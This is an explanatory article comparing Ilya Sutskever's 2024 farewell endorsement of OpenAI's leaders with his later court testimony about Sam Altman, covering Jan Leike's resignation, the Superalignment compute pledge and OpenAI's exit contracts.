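# Ilya Sutskever's May 2024 endorsement of OpenAI's leaders and his later testimony about Sam Altman

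## What Sutskever and Leike said in public when they left

On 14 May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced that he was leaving. He wrote that he was confident that, under chief executive Sam Altman and three other leaders, OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Two years later, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he told a federal court in Oakland that before November 2023 he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". He also testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI.

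Sutskever became known for his work on neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI systems. He was one of the three scientists behind AlexNet, a 2012 network that Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) call the field's Big Bang in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*. Metz (2024) recounts in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that Sutskever did research at the University of Toronto and at Google before Elon Musk recruited him to OpenAI, where he was research director from its founding in 2015. OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It restructured in 2019 to raise capital and left the nonprofit's board in charge.

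In July 2023 Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment (research into making AI systems follow human intent), started the Superalignment team to work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. They wrote in the team's announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), that OpenAI had no way of steering such a system or of "preventing it from going rogue", because existing methods depend on people supervising the AI, and people could not reliably supervise something much smarter than themselves. They planned to build an AI researcher of roughly human ability, check and stress-test it, and then use large amounts of computing power to have it work on the alignment of superintelligence. They aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years, and OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured as of that July.

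Four months later the board dismissed Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced on 17 November that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Sutskever voted for the dismissal with the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost the chairmanship and quit in protest, and within days nearly all of the roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman came back (National Post, 2024). Sutskever signed it too, and wrote on X on 20 November, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." Altman had his job back by 22 November (Gordon, 2023), and Sutskever soon lost his board seat. In a message that OpenAI published, Altman wrote that he harboured "zero ill will" towards Sutskever and that they were discussing how Sutskever could continue at the company. Little visibly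 came of this, and Gizmodo (2024) described Sutskever's status over the next six months as unclear.

### The farewell post

*OpenAI Chief Scientist Ilya Sutskever is leaving the AI company* (Chandler, 2024) reproduced Sutskever's short message on X in full. Sutskever began, "After almost a decade, I have made the decision to leave OpenAI." He then called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous". That comment is about the company's success, and a person could write it whatever they thought of Altman's honesty.

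Sutskever then predicted, "I'm confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". He gave no date or probability and did not say what would count as safe. He wrote that OpenAI would do this "under the leadership of" Altman, Brockman and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, "and now, under the excellent research leadership of" Jakub Pachocki, his successor as chief scientist. Of the four, he called only Pachocki's leadership excellent, though a departing scientist would probably say something kind about his replacement anyway.

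Retellings tend to shorten this list. Maginative (2024), for instance, listed only Altman, Murati and Pachocki, leaving out Brockman. The full list, and Murati's place in it especially, affects how one reads the endorsement. The board, including Sutskever, had made her interim chief executive in November 2023 and declared its "utmost confidence" in her. Reuters reported that he testified in 2026 that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". His confidence in her therefore fits what he had done before, but his endorsement of Altman, whom he named first, clashes with the testimony. One could read the post as trust in a group that included at least one person who shared his doubts, but nothing in the wording singles her out, and Altman was in charge.

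The forecast is also narrower than the work Sutskever had been leading. In a footnote to the 2023 announcement, he and Leike explained that they chose superintelligence rather than AGI "to stress a much higher capability level". Someone could consistently believe that OpenAI would handle AGI well and that nobody yet knew how to control what might come after it. It isn't known whether Sutskever had this distinction in mind when he wrote the post.

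In the rest of the post, Sutskever thanked his colleagues and mentioned his next project. He called it "an honor and a privilege to have worked together", wrote that he would miss everyone dearly, and signed off with "So long, and thanks for everything." He also posted a photograph of himself with the four people he had named, which Maginative took as an attempt to dispel rumours of ill feeling. He described the project as "very personally meaningful to me" and said he would share details "in due time". It became Safe Superintelligence, the AI company he co-founded in June 2024. When Musk's lawyers questioned him under oath in October 2025, he again gave a positive reason for leaving, "a big new vision", according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. Neither the post nor that phrase explains why he could not pursue the idea at OpenAI.

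Altman answered the same day in a message to staff, which OpenAI (2024) published. He called Sutskever "a dear friend" and one of the greatest minds of their generation, and committed himself to "finishing the mission we started together". His opening line, "Ilya and OpenAI are going to part ways", is less clear than Sutskever's own statement about whose decision it was. Both men called Sutskever's new project "personally meaningful", so one of them had probably seen the other's text. Altman was "very confident" that Pachocki would bring "rapid and safe progress". He did not mention the Superalignment team or who would now lead it. Brockman recalled that Sutskever had officiated at his civil wedding, and Pachocki thanked Sutskever as a mentor.

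Some of the press took the post at face value. In *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, Hetzner (2024) wrote the next morning that Sutskever seemed to suggest he was leaving to pursue other interests, not over safety, which is a fair reading of the post. Hetzner grouped his departure with those of other safety researchers: Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking; William Saunders; and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned after losing confidence in the company.

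As the week went on, Leike's criticism began to influence accounts of Sutskever's exit. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reported that both men left after complaining that safety was taking a back seat, but Sutskever had made no such complaint in public. A commentary in Lawfare took the loss of both men and their team as a sign that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously, but quoted only Leike in support. In June, Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who had taught Sutskever, told Bloomberg that people like Sutskever had wanted "significant resources to be spent on safety" and that people like Altman, interested in profits, had not, as Fortune (2024) reported. Hinton's account carries some weight because he knew Sutskever, but he was describing a dispute inside a company where he did not work.

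### Leike's thread

Leike announced his departure within hours of Sutskever's, writing only "I resigned." He explained his decision in a thread on X on Friday 17 May, the day after his last day at the company. The blogger thezvi reproduced the thread and its replies in *OpenAI*. Bloomberg reported that Sutskever's exit had been the last straw for Leike.

Leike began his thread by saying that he loved his team and that OpenAI was full of "exceptionally smart, kind, and effective talent". He had joined because he expected it to be the best place in the world for research on controlling AI smarter than people. But he had been disagreeing with the leadership over "the company's core priorities for quite some time", and they had finally reached "a breaking point".

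Leike wanted OpenAI to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, and he listed security, monitoring, preparedness, robustness against attack, alignment, confidentiality and effects on society. Several of these have little to do with superintelligence and are problems for the models a company expects to release in the next year or two, so his complaint went well beyond his own team's budget. He wrote of OpenAI's prospects for solving them: "I am concerned we aren't on a trajectory to get there."

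Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for "the past few months" and had sometimes been "struggling for compute" (computing power). He described a longer period in the line that newspapers quoted most, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" over "the past years". Sutskever was chief scientist during those years and a director until November 2023, so the charge, if fair, falls partly on a company he helped to run.

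Leike named no one, and thezvi found the omission of Altman conspicuous. Leike called on OpenAI to become "a safety-first AGI company" and told its staff he believed they could "ship" the cultural change it needed.

### The 20% pledge

Leike's complaint about computing power is the easiest of his points to check, because OpenAI had put a number on its commitment. In 2023, the company committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike said at the time that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

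*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never received anything close to 20%. It drew a far smaller share from the company's quarterly budget. Researchers could also ask for "flex" capacity between budgets, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. A member of the team also told TechCrunch that requests for even a fraction of the promised amount often failed. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

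That is good support for what Leike wrote, though the sources were anonymous and close to one side of the dispute. It is weaker support for the claim that OpenAI had already broken its promise by May 2024, because the promise was so vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a percent or two for three years and most of it in the fourth. At 5% a year, the team would have been due only about 4% of the July 2023 stock after ten months. The fraction also applied only to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it might amount to quite little by 2027 if the company's total kept growing exponentially, as Zack Stein-Perlman pointed out in a comment that thezvi collected. OpenAI had also pledged the computing power to superintelligence alignment in general, with the new team as its main bet and other teams expected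 to contribute.

After Leike resigned, OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. The company said it was spreading the team's work across the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). The team had existed for ten months of its planned four years.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it grew worse after Altman's firing in November 2023, and some attributed this to the loss of Sutskever, the only person on the team with enough standing to win arguments over resources. They also said that he never came back to work after Altman's return, had no access to the team's research and played no part in directing it, contrary to reports that he was still leading the team remotely. One source said the team had had these problems from the start.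 If the five are right, the shortage was worst while Sutskever was away, and he may have known of it only secondhand when he wrote his endorsement. If the other source is right, he endorsed the leadership even though the team had gone short while he was running it.

### OpenAI's replies to Leike

In a brief first response, Altman conceded that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do" and promised a longer post. That post, signed by both Altman and Brockman, came out on Saturday 18 May.

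Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks of AGI and had called for international governance before such calls were popular. They also said it had laid foundations for releasing more capable systems safely, citing its work on GPT-4, the previous year's model. They expected things to get harder and said safety work had to rise "to match the stakes of each new model". As an example, they pointed to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's 2023 procedure for assessing dangerous capabilities. They wrote that they did not yet know when they would reach their safety bar for releases, "and it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". Because there was "no proven playbook", they said they would rely on testing and on close feedback from real systems.

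With their remark about release timelines, Altman and Brockman responded to Leike's charge that products came first, at least by stating their intent. The rest of their statement mostly did not address his criticisms. They did not mention the 20% pledge, the refused requests or the end of the Superalignment team, and they did not dispute Leike's account of how the leadership had treated his team. thezvi thought the statement contained no new information, which seems about right as far as facts go. Kahn, however, read it as putting more weight on testing the models OpenAI was currently building and less on theoretical work about controlling much more powerful ones. On that reading, the disagreement was real and the leadership had stated its side.

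### Where the two men contradict each other

Most of what Sutskever and Leike wrote is compatible. OpenAI's rise could be miraculous while its safety work lagged, and rapid commercial success is a common cause of such a lag. Both men praised their colleagues. Each gave a reason for his own exit, and those reasons can differ even though they left in the same week. Their statements do not conflict on computing power because Sutskever did not mention it.

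Their statements conflict over where OpenAI was heading. Sutskever was confident that it would build AGI safely, while Leike was concerned that it was not on course to solve the problems on which safety depended. A person who expected OpenAI to correct itself could still agree with both, because Leike was describing its course in May 2024, which he thought the staff could change, and Sutskever was predicting the eventual outcome.

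That reconciliation fails because Sutskever tied his confidence to the leaders by name, with the words "under the leadership of", while Leike disagreed with the leadership's priorities and placed his hope in the employees. If the leaders had the wrong priorities and kept them through a long argument with their own head of alignment, their leadership is a poor reason to expect a safe result. Either one of the two men was mistaken about this, or one of them did not mean what he wrote.

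Leike was better placed to know about the preceding six months because he had been at work, while Sutskever, according to Kahn's sources, had not. Sutskever did have years of close contact with Altman, and what he later told the court about that experience tends to support Leike's view. He also testified that the Superalignment team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. The leaders he had endorsed closed that team within days of his post.

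### How much a farewell post can reveal

A statement is evidence of a belief to the extent that someone without the belief would have been less likely to make it. By that test, the thanks in Sutskever's post are almost no evidence of what he believed, because departing executives write such things whatever they think. Readers in May 2024 also treated such courtesies as routine. Several of the people thezvi quoted took Leike's bare "I resigned" as a bad sign because it left out the courtesies.

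The forecast about AGI is harder to dismiss, because custom does not require a chief scientist to vouch for the safety of his former company's future products, and Leike left without doing so. But Sutskever had helped to fire Altman and had led the team responsible for the most extreme risks, and for six months people online had been asking "What did Ilya see?" If he had thanked everyone and said nothing about safety, many readers would have taken the silence as a warning. So he had an unusually strong reason to include some reassurance if he wanted to leave quietly. OpenAI's exit contracts, which at the time penalised criticism of the company, added to that reason. The post shows that he was willing to endorse Altman's leadership in public, but not whether he was reporting a belief, expressing a hope or avoiding conflict.

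Sutskever's own record gives another reason for caution. Hetzner and Ivanova reported that the staff letter he signed in November 2023 accused the board of failing to provide evidence for its allegations against Altman. Sutskever later testified that he had compiled a document of such evidence for the board. The regret he posted the day he signed the letter may well have been sincere, since he could be sorry for the damage to the company and still believe every allegation. But readers could not have known from his post that the document existed.

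## What he told the board in 2023 and the courts in 2025 and 2026

In 2023, Sutskever sent the independent directors a 52-page memo making his case against Altman. He voted to dismiss Altman that November, then endorsed him six months later in his farewell post on X. He later testified under oath in a deposition (questioning before a trial) on 1 October 2025 and in court on 11 May 2026. Both were part of *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had helped to fund.

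The lawyers mostly asked Sutskever what he had thought in 2023. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, read out the memo's main charge and asked whether that was Sutskever's view "at the time", and Sutskever answered, "Correct." So the testimony does not by itself show that he trusted Altman in May 2024 and lost that trust later. He had distrusted Altman before the endorsement, which leaves the question of how he could endorse him half a year after trying to have him dismissed.

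Some of the distrust went back to September 2017, during a fight with Musk over who would control a for-profit OpenAI. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Altman, "We haven't been able to fully trust your judgements throughout this process", and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*. An adviser to Musk reported that month that Altman had "lost a lot of trust" in the two of them. Sutskever and Altman then ran OpenAI together for six more years, so Sutskever could evidently work under Altman despite serious doubts about him.

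### The two memos

Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for "at least a year" before November 2023. He would not call it planning, because removal had not seemed feasible. He had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which came about after a series of departures. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Toner, in video testimony, described Sutskever confiding his concerns as a starting point for the board's decision. After some discussion, the independent directors asked him for supporting screenshots. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo.

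Reuters, however, reported from the trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. The deposition transcript is more reliable because it records his own words, and in it the year refers to how long he had considered removing Altman. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) and ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* are consistent with the transcript, as both report that he had been concerned about Altman's leadership for about a year. Under oath, he described a long-held opinion that he wrote up when directors asked him to support it, which looks less like a campaign than a year of gathering evidence would.

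On the memo's first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. When Molo asked what action Sutskever had thought appropriate, he replied, "Termination." He kept the memo from Altman because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent it as a disappearing email because he worried about leaks.

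He also wrote a similar memo criticising Brockman and sent it to the board. His lawyers had a copy but had not handed it over by the time of the deposition, and the two sides argued on the record about whether Musk's team had asked for it. The published testimony does not show what he criticised Brockman for or what he wanted the board to do about him.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the safety board

Much of what the lawyers asked Sutskever about in the memo concerned how Altman treated the people under him. One section, which Sutskever had titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", dealt directly with safety procedure. The DSB was the deployment safety board, which reviewed new models before release, and Jason was Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer. The allegation was that Altman had falsely told Murati that OpenAI's legal department saw no need for GPT-4 Turbo, a version of the company's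 main model, to go through the safety board.

Sutskever had heard the story from Murati and had never spoken to Kwon about it. In the deposition he said he did not know whether the model had gone through the review in the end. He had also realised in hindsight that he did not know whether Altman had supported or opposed a review.

Murati's own testimony is much better evidence. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that a lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department's view, and she answered "no". She had checked with Kwon and found that his account did not match Altman's. According to a short summary by AI Directory, she then made sure the model went through the safety board anyway. She directly witnessed both conversations, though Kwon would have to confirm what the lawyers had decided. She also described her criticism of Altman as entirely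 about management.

McCauley testified that this episode was one of the reasons for the firing and that the directors had seen screenshots of it. Heath went through her deposition, along with other evidence, in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* in January 2026. She confirmed two similar incidents. Altman had told the directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, a claim McCauley considered a misrepresentation, and he had not told them that a test version of GPT-4 was released in India without the safety board's review. Toner added that Altman had stalled when the directors wanted an AI safety expert to join them, and that he generally proposed people from commercial startups.

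If Murati is right, Altman gave a false reason for skipping a safety check on GPT-4 Turbo, and the check happened because she did not take his word for it. None of this suggests that the model was dangerous, and for a 2023 chatbot model the incident is minor. It matters more for a forecast that Altman would lead OpenAI safely to AGI, because far more would then depend on whether people at the company could believe what he told them about such checks.

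### The four leaders in the memos

In the farewell post Sutskever rested his confidence on four people, and all four figure in what he had told the board.

Sutskever had wanted Altman dismissed. The second memo was about Brockman, and the first repeated an unflattering claim about how Brockman had left an earlier employer. Sutskever had heard the claim from Murati and never asked Brockman about it. Sutskever and Brockman had once been close. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Brockman told the court they were "joined at the hip" until the firing. An OpenAI lawyer said Sutskever had been estranged from both Brockman and Altman ever since, despite attempts to repair things. They still had some contact, since Sutskever estimated in his deposition that he last spoke with Brockman in about the summer of 2024 and with Altman around the end of that year.

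Murati was Sutskever's main source. He testified that most or all of the screenshots came from her, and one section of the memo accused Altman of subtle retaliation after she had given him critical feedback. But after the board removed Altman, she worked to bring him back. In June 2026 she said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart otherwise, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026).

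Pachocki was involved in an episode that Sutskever had experienced himself. Sutskever summarised it in the memo as "Sam lying, undermining Mira, undermining Ilya, and pitting Jakub against Ilya". When asked in the deposition what the lying had been, he said that Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked whether he had perceived that as lying. His own lawyer objected, and the transcript shows no answer. The question was fair because a chief executive who tells two rivals different things may be deceiving them, or may be putting off a decision he doesn't want to make. Either way, the complaint was about Altman, and nothing in the published testimony counts against Pachocki.

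Two of the four were people Sutskever had complained about to the board, and the other two were people he thought Altman had undermined or used. His complaints therefore conflict with the post more than they would if they concerned Altman alone. The memo's main complaint was that Altman damaged the way the leadership worked together, yet in the post Sutskever gave that same leadership as his reason for confidence. His "grand goal" remark at the trial rested on the same complaint, since he described an "environment where executives don't have the correct information". According to Piedmont Exedra, he had already linked this complaint to safe AGI in the memo.

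### How much of it he had checked

Eddy spent much of her questioning on how little of the memo Sutskever had verified, and he conceded most of her points. The memo's claim that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run, came from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever had not asked Lightcap about it. The claim that Altman had set Murati against Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded the rival company Anthropic, also came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to Diane Yoon either, though he had named her as present at meetings between Murati and Altman. When Eddy asked why he had not gone to any of these people, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

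He sometimes knew little even about events he was involved in. In one passage he faulted Altman for indecision rather than lying, because Altman had neither accepted nor rejected a demand by Dario Amodei, Daniela's brother, to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. He told Eddy that he didn't know exactly what Amodei's conditions were, but he thought they were unfair and that Altman should have refused outright.

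Sutskever said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", and that secondhand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation". He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain colleagues, including Bob McGrew, but he did not know whether anyone had done so. He called the process that led to the firing "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. In court he added that the directors had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good".

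These are serious admissions, and they came from a witness who still owned OpenAI shares and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. They considerably weaken the memo as proof that particular events took place, but much less as evidence of what Sutskever believed in 2023. He could have sincerely believed what he was told even though he failed to check it, and he testified, "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me."

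The directors also had reasons to distrust Altman that did not come from Murati. Toner testified that they learned Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund only after D'Angelo heard questions about it at a dinner and wrote to ask. She also said that in April 2023 Altman told the board that D'Angelo had too great a conflict of interest to remain a director, although the case plainly did not meet the standard the directors had agreed on. Toner lost her own seat in the affair, so she is hardly a neutral witness, but she was describing exchanges she had taken part in.

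### What OpenAI's review found, and what Altman answered

After Altman's return, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, two months before the farewell post. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its discretion in dismissing Altman, but his conduct had not required it. The summary attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Altman and Brockman stayed in charge.

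The summary's account of safety seems to conflict with McCauley's testimony about the safety board. Both could be true if the directors worried that Altman had misinformed them about reviews, not that any product was unsafe. The summary also did not conclude that Altman had told the truth. It addressed a different question, whether the board was obliged to remove him, and OpenAI did not publish the evidence behind it.

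WilmerHale interviewed Sutskever. He testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the two new directors Eddy asked about, but that he had been "too removed" to judge the investigation's integrity. McCauley was less comfortable, and recalled that Taylor himself had apparently raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a concern when the old board was considering him as a director. Taylor, who now chairs OpenAI's board, testified that Altman had been "forthright with me and the other board members".

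Altman denied the charge in general terms. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the jury. When Molo told him that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he replied that he had heard people say so. He acknowledged "a breakdown of trust between me and the board" but attributed it to misunderstandings and said he had never meant to deceive the directors, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. His position is much the same as the WilmerHale summary's, but it does not resolve the GPT-4 Turbo episode, in which Murati contradicted a specific statement.

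Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether Altman had lied to his executives or his board. During the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said that the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", as Bloomberg Law reported in *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). But on 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, and the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. Even a verdict on the merits might not have settled whether Altman had lied, because Musk's claims were about the nonprofit and the money.

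### What he thought by May 2024

Sutskever's stated reason for backing Altman's return gives little support to the theory that he endorsed OpenAI's leaders in May 2024 because he had changed his mind about Altman since November 2023. Asked in the deposition why he had withdrawn his support for the firing, he said, "Because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." He gave the same reason in court and called the move "a Hail Mary", the American football term for a desperate long throw at the end of a game.

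That week, while still on the board, Sutskever signed the employees' letter telling the board that it lacked the "competence to oversee OpenAI" (Fortune, 2023). He had therefore publicly taken Altman's side once before his May 2024 endorsement. He testified that he did so to save the company, and did not say that he had come to trust Altman or had found the memo to be wrong.

He had also kept his view of Altman well hidden before the firing. During the year in which he was considering Altman's removal, he launched the Superalignment team, in July 2023, with a large public promise from the company. He and Altman probably also discussed asking Toner to leave the board during that period. She had published an article in October 2023 that he remembered as praising Anthropic, and he testified that he had supported her removal "at least at one point". None of this has to be hypocrisy, since he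 may well have agreed with Altman about Toner, but it makes Sutskever's outward cooperation weak evidence of his private opinion of Altman.

His attachment to OpenAI itself seems to have been real throughout. He recalled that on the weekend after the firing, the other directors were open to a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, and that he was "very unhappy about it". When Toner told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission, his own answer was "definitely" no. In court he said, "I felt like I put my life into it". He also still thought highly of the Superalignment team's research into keeping "unbelievably powerful AI" under control. He could have sincerely hoped that OpenAI would succeed whatever he thought of Altman, but his post named Altman among the leaders it endorsed.

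There is also little sign that new facts had cleared Altman in Sutskever's eyes. After Sutskever admitted that his knowledge of the GPT-4 Turbo episode was secondhand, Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, and he said no. By October 2025 he was less sure of how he knew some of what he had written, but he did not retract it. He did not say when he had become more cautious. If it was before May 2024, perhaps while WilmerHale was questioning him, his endorsement is somewhat easier to understand.

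Sutskever said in the deposition that his view "right now" was that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at handling power. He compared it to "choosing between different politicians" and thought it very hard, though worth trying, for anyone "who would be described as a saint" to get there. Someone who thinks this way could regard Altman as dishonest and still find him acceptable compared with the other people likely to build AGI. That would be a coherent but bleak reason to endorse him. But Sutskever said this seventeen months after the post, when he was running a rival company, and in the post he had promised a good outcome, which goes well beyond preferring one flawed leader to another.

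In the published excerpts of the deposition, Molo asks Sutskever why he left OpenAI, but no lawyer asks about his farewell post. The excerpts cover fewer than thirty pages of a transcript that runs past page 350, so a lawyer may well have asked about it in a part that remains sealed.

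## Why he may have written it: belief, courtesy, contract and money

Sutskever has not explained the farewell post in any published testimony, so one has to infer his reasons from how he behaved and what he stood to lose. He may have believed what he wrote. He may have wanted to be polite to old colleagues and to protect a company he had helped build. OpenAI's exit contracts, or his very large shareholding, may have discouraged him from writing anything else. Or he may have been sincere in May 2024 and lost confidence afterwards. More than one of these could be true, since people often state a hope more firmly when they also have a reason to please.

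### The case that he believed it

Sutskever had some grounds for thinking better of OpenAI in May 2024 than in November 2023. The company had new directors, and a law firm had looked into Altman's firing. If Sutskever had worried that nobody could check Altman, these changes might have reassured him. In June 2024 he told Bloomberg that he and Altman were on good terms and that OpenAI knew about his next company "in broad strokes", according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever launches AI firm focused on safety above all*.

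He may even have come close to going back. The Wall Street Journal reported this in September 2024, in an article that Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* summarises. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's "collapse" fears reportedly date back to Chief Scientist*, executives feared that the company would collapse after he left, and they tried to win him back with a new offer. Brockman and Murati took letters from his colleagues to his home, and Altman visited him too. Sutskever seemed to be changing his mind when Brockman phoned to withdraw the offer, because OpenAI could not find a suitable position for him in its new structure.

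This is one newspaper's account, and an OpenAI source disputed the article when Business Insider asked about it. But the reply that Windows Central quotes is about how fast the company had grown, not about the visits. Sutskever later estimated that he last spoke to Brockman in about the summer of 2024, which is consistent with the story but does not confirm it. It seems more likely than not that something like this happened.

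If it did, Sutskever was willing, soon after writing the post, to consider working for the same people again. That would be odd for someone who privately considered their leadership a danger to the world, unless he hoped to improve things from inside. It is weaker evidence of what he thought of Altman in particular. He had already worked under Altman for at least a year while wanting him gone, so a willingness to return may show only how attached he was to OpenAI.

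The reason he gave in his deposition for leaving, the "big new vision", was about research. He said it had seemed a better fit for a new company. When Molo asked what the new company was for, he answered that he had "a new idea of how to do things" and wanted to try it. That answer is consistent with confidence in OpenAI, but it is hard to reconcile with the Journal's story, in which he was ready to consider putting the vision aside or pursuing it at OpenAI.

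The new company's launch statement fits the belief explanation less well. On 19 June 2024, five weeks after the post, Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* that the founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" and a business model "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". According to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*, Sutskever told Bloomberg that SSI would release nothing before it had built a safe superintelligence, and that by "safe" he meant safe in the sense of nuclear safety. OpenAI, by contrast, was selling ChatGPT to the public and had just launched a new model.

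SSI's founders did not name OpenAI, and any startup looking for money and staff will explain how it differs from the market leader. SSI was also aiming at superintelligence, while the post's forecast was about AGI. Still, Sutskever evidently thought commercial pressure got in the way of safe AI, and he had just expressed confidence in the leaders of a company under a great deal of it. He could hold both views if he thought the pressure made OpenAI's work harder without making it unsafe, but nothing in the post suggests such a reservation.

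### Courtesy, and care for the company

Sutskever had already written warmly about an outcome he had recently tried to prevent. When Altman returned in November 2023, Sutskever posted, "There exists no sentence in any language that conveys how happy I am," as Mollman (2023) reported. His happiness may well have been real, because he had backed the return to save OpenAI, and the company had survived. But readers would naturally have taken the post as joy at having Altman back. The farewell post could be ambiguous in the same way, with real affection for the company expressed as confidence in its leaders.

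He also knew by then how much damage he could do. He testified that before the firing he had not expected OpenAI's employees "to feel strongly either way", but most of them threatened to leave after it. If the Journal was right, even his friendly exit in May 2024 alarmed the executives. Resigning with a public warning about Altman might have set off a second crisis at a company he still cared about. "I felt a great deal of ownership of OpenAI," he told the court two years later, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

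This accounts well for the post's tone and its list of names. Once he had decided to reassure people about the leadership, he could hardly leave out the chief executive or the president without the press noticing. It accounts less well for why he vouched for safety at all. If he thought Altman's OpenAI was likely to build AGI badly, reassuring the public would have been a very large favour to old colleagues, especially from the man who had led the work on the worst risks. His protectiveness also had limits, since he launched a competitor within weeks and took a colleague with him.

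Courtesy and attachment therefore explain the post best if he was unsure about OpenAI's prospects. He could then have expressed his hopes without mentioning his doubts. If he had been convinced that the company was heading for disaster, he would have needed a stronger motive to write it.

### OpenAI's exit contracts

OpenAI's contracts could have given Sutskever a reason to endorse its leaders. Employees received much of their pay as equity, and they assumed it was theirs for good once it had vested, meaning once they had worked long enough to earn it. But under the documents that set up the holding company for this equity, departing employees would lose their vested equity unless they signed a general release within 60 days. When someone left, OpenAI sent a letter repeating this condition, along with an agreement to sign. The agreement contained a non-disparagement clause, a promise never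 to criticise the company. In return, the employee got only permission to keep what he or she had already earned.

Piper (2024) revealed this in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, published by Vox on 17 May, three days after the farewell post and on the same day as Leike's thread. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, she wrote that the ban on criticism lasted for life and that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it. People who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars.

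Piper's second article, on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". After another employee refused to sign and got legal advice, OpenAI changed its threat, telling him that he could not take part in future tender offers. These are the occasional chances for a private company's shareholders to sell their shares, so he might keep his equity but never be able to sell it.

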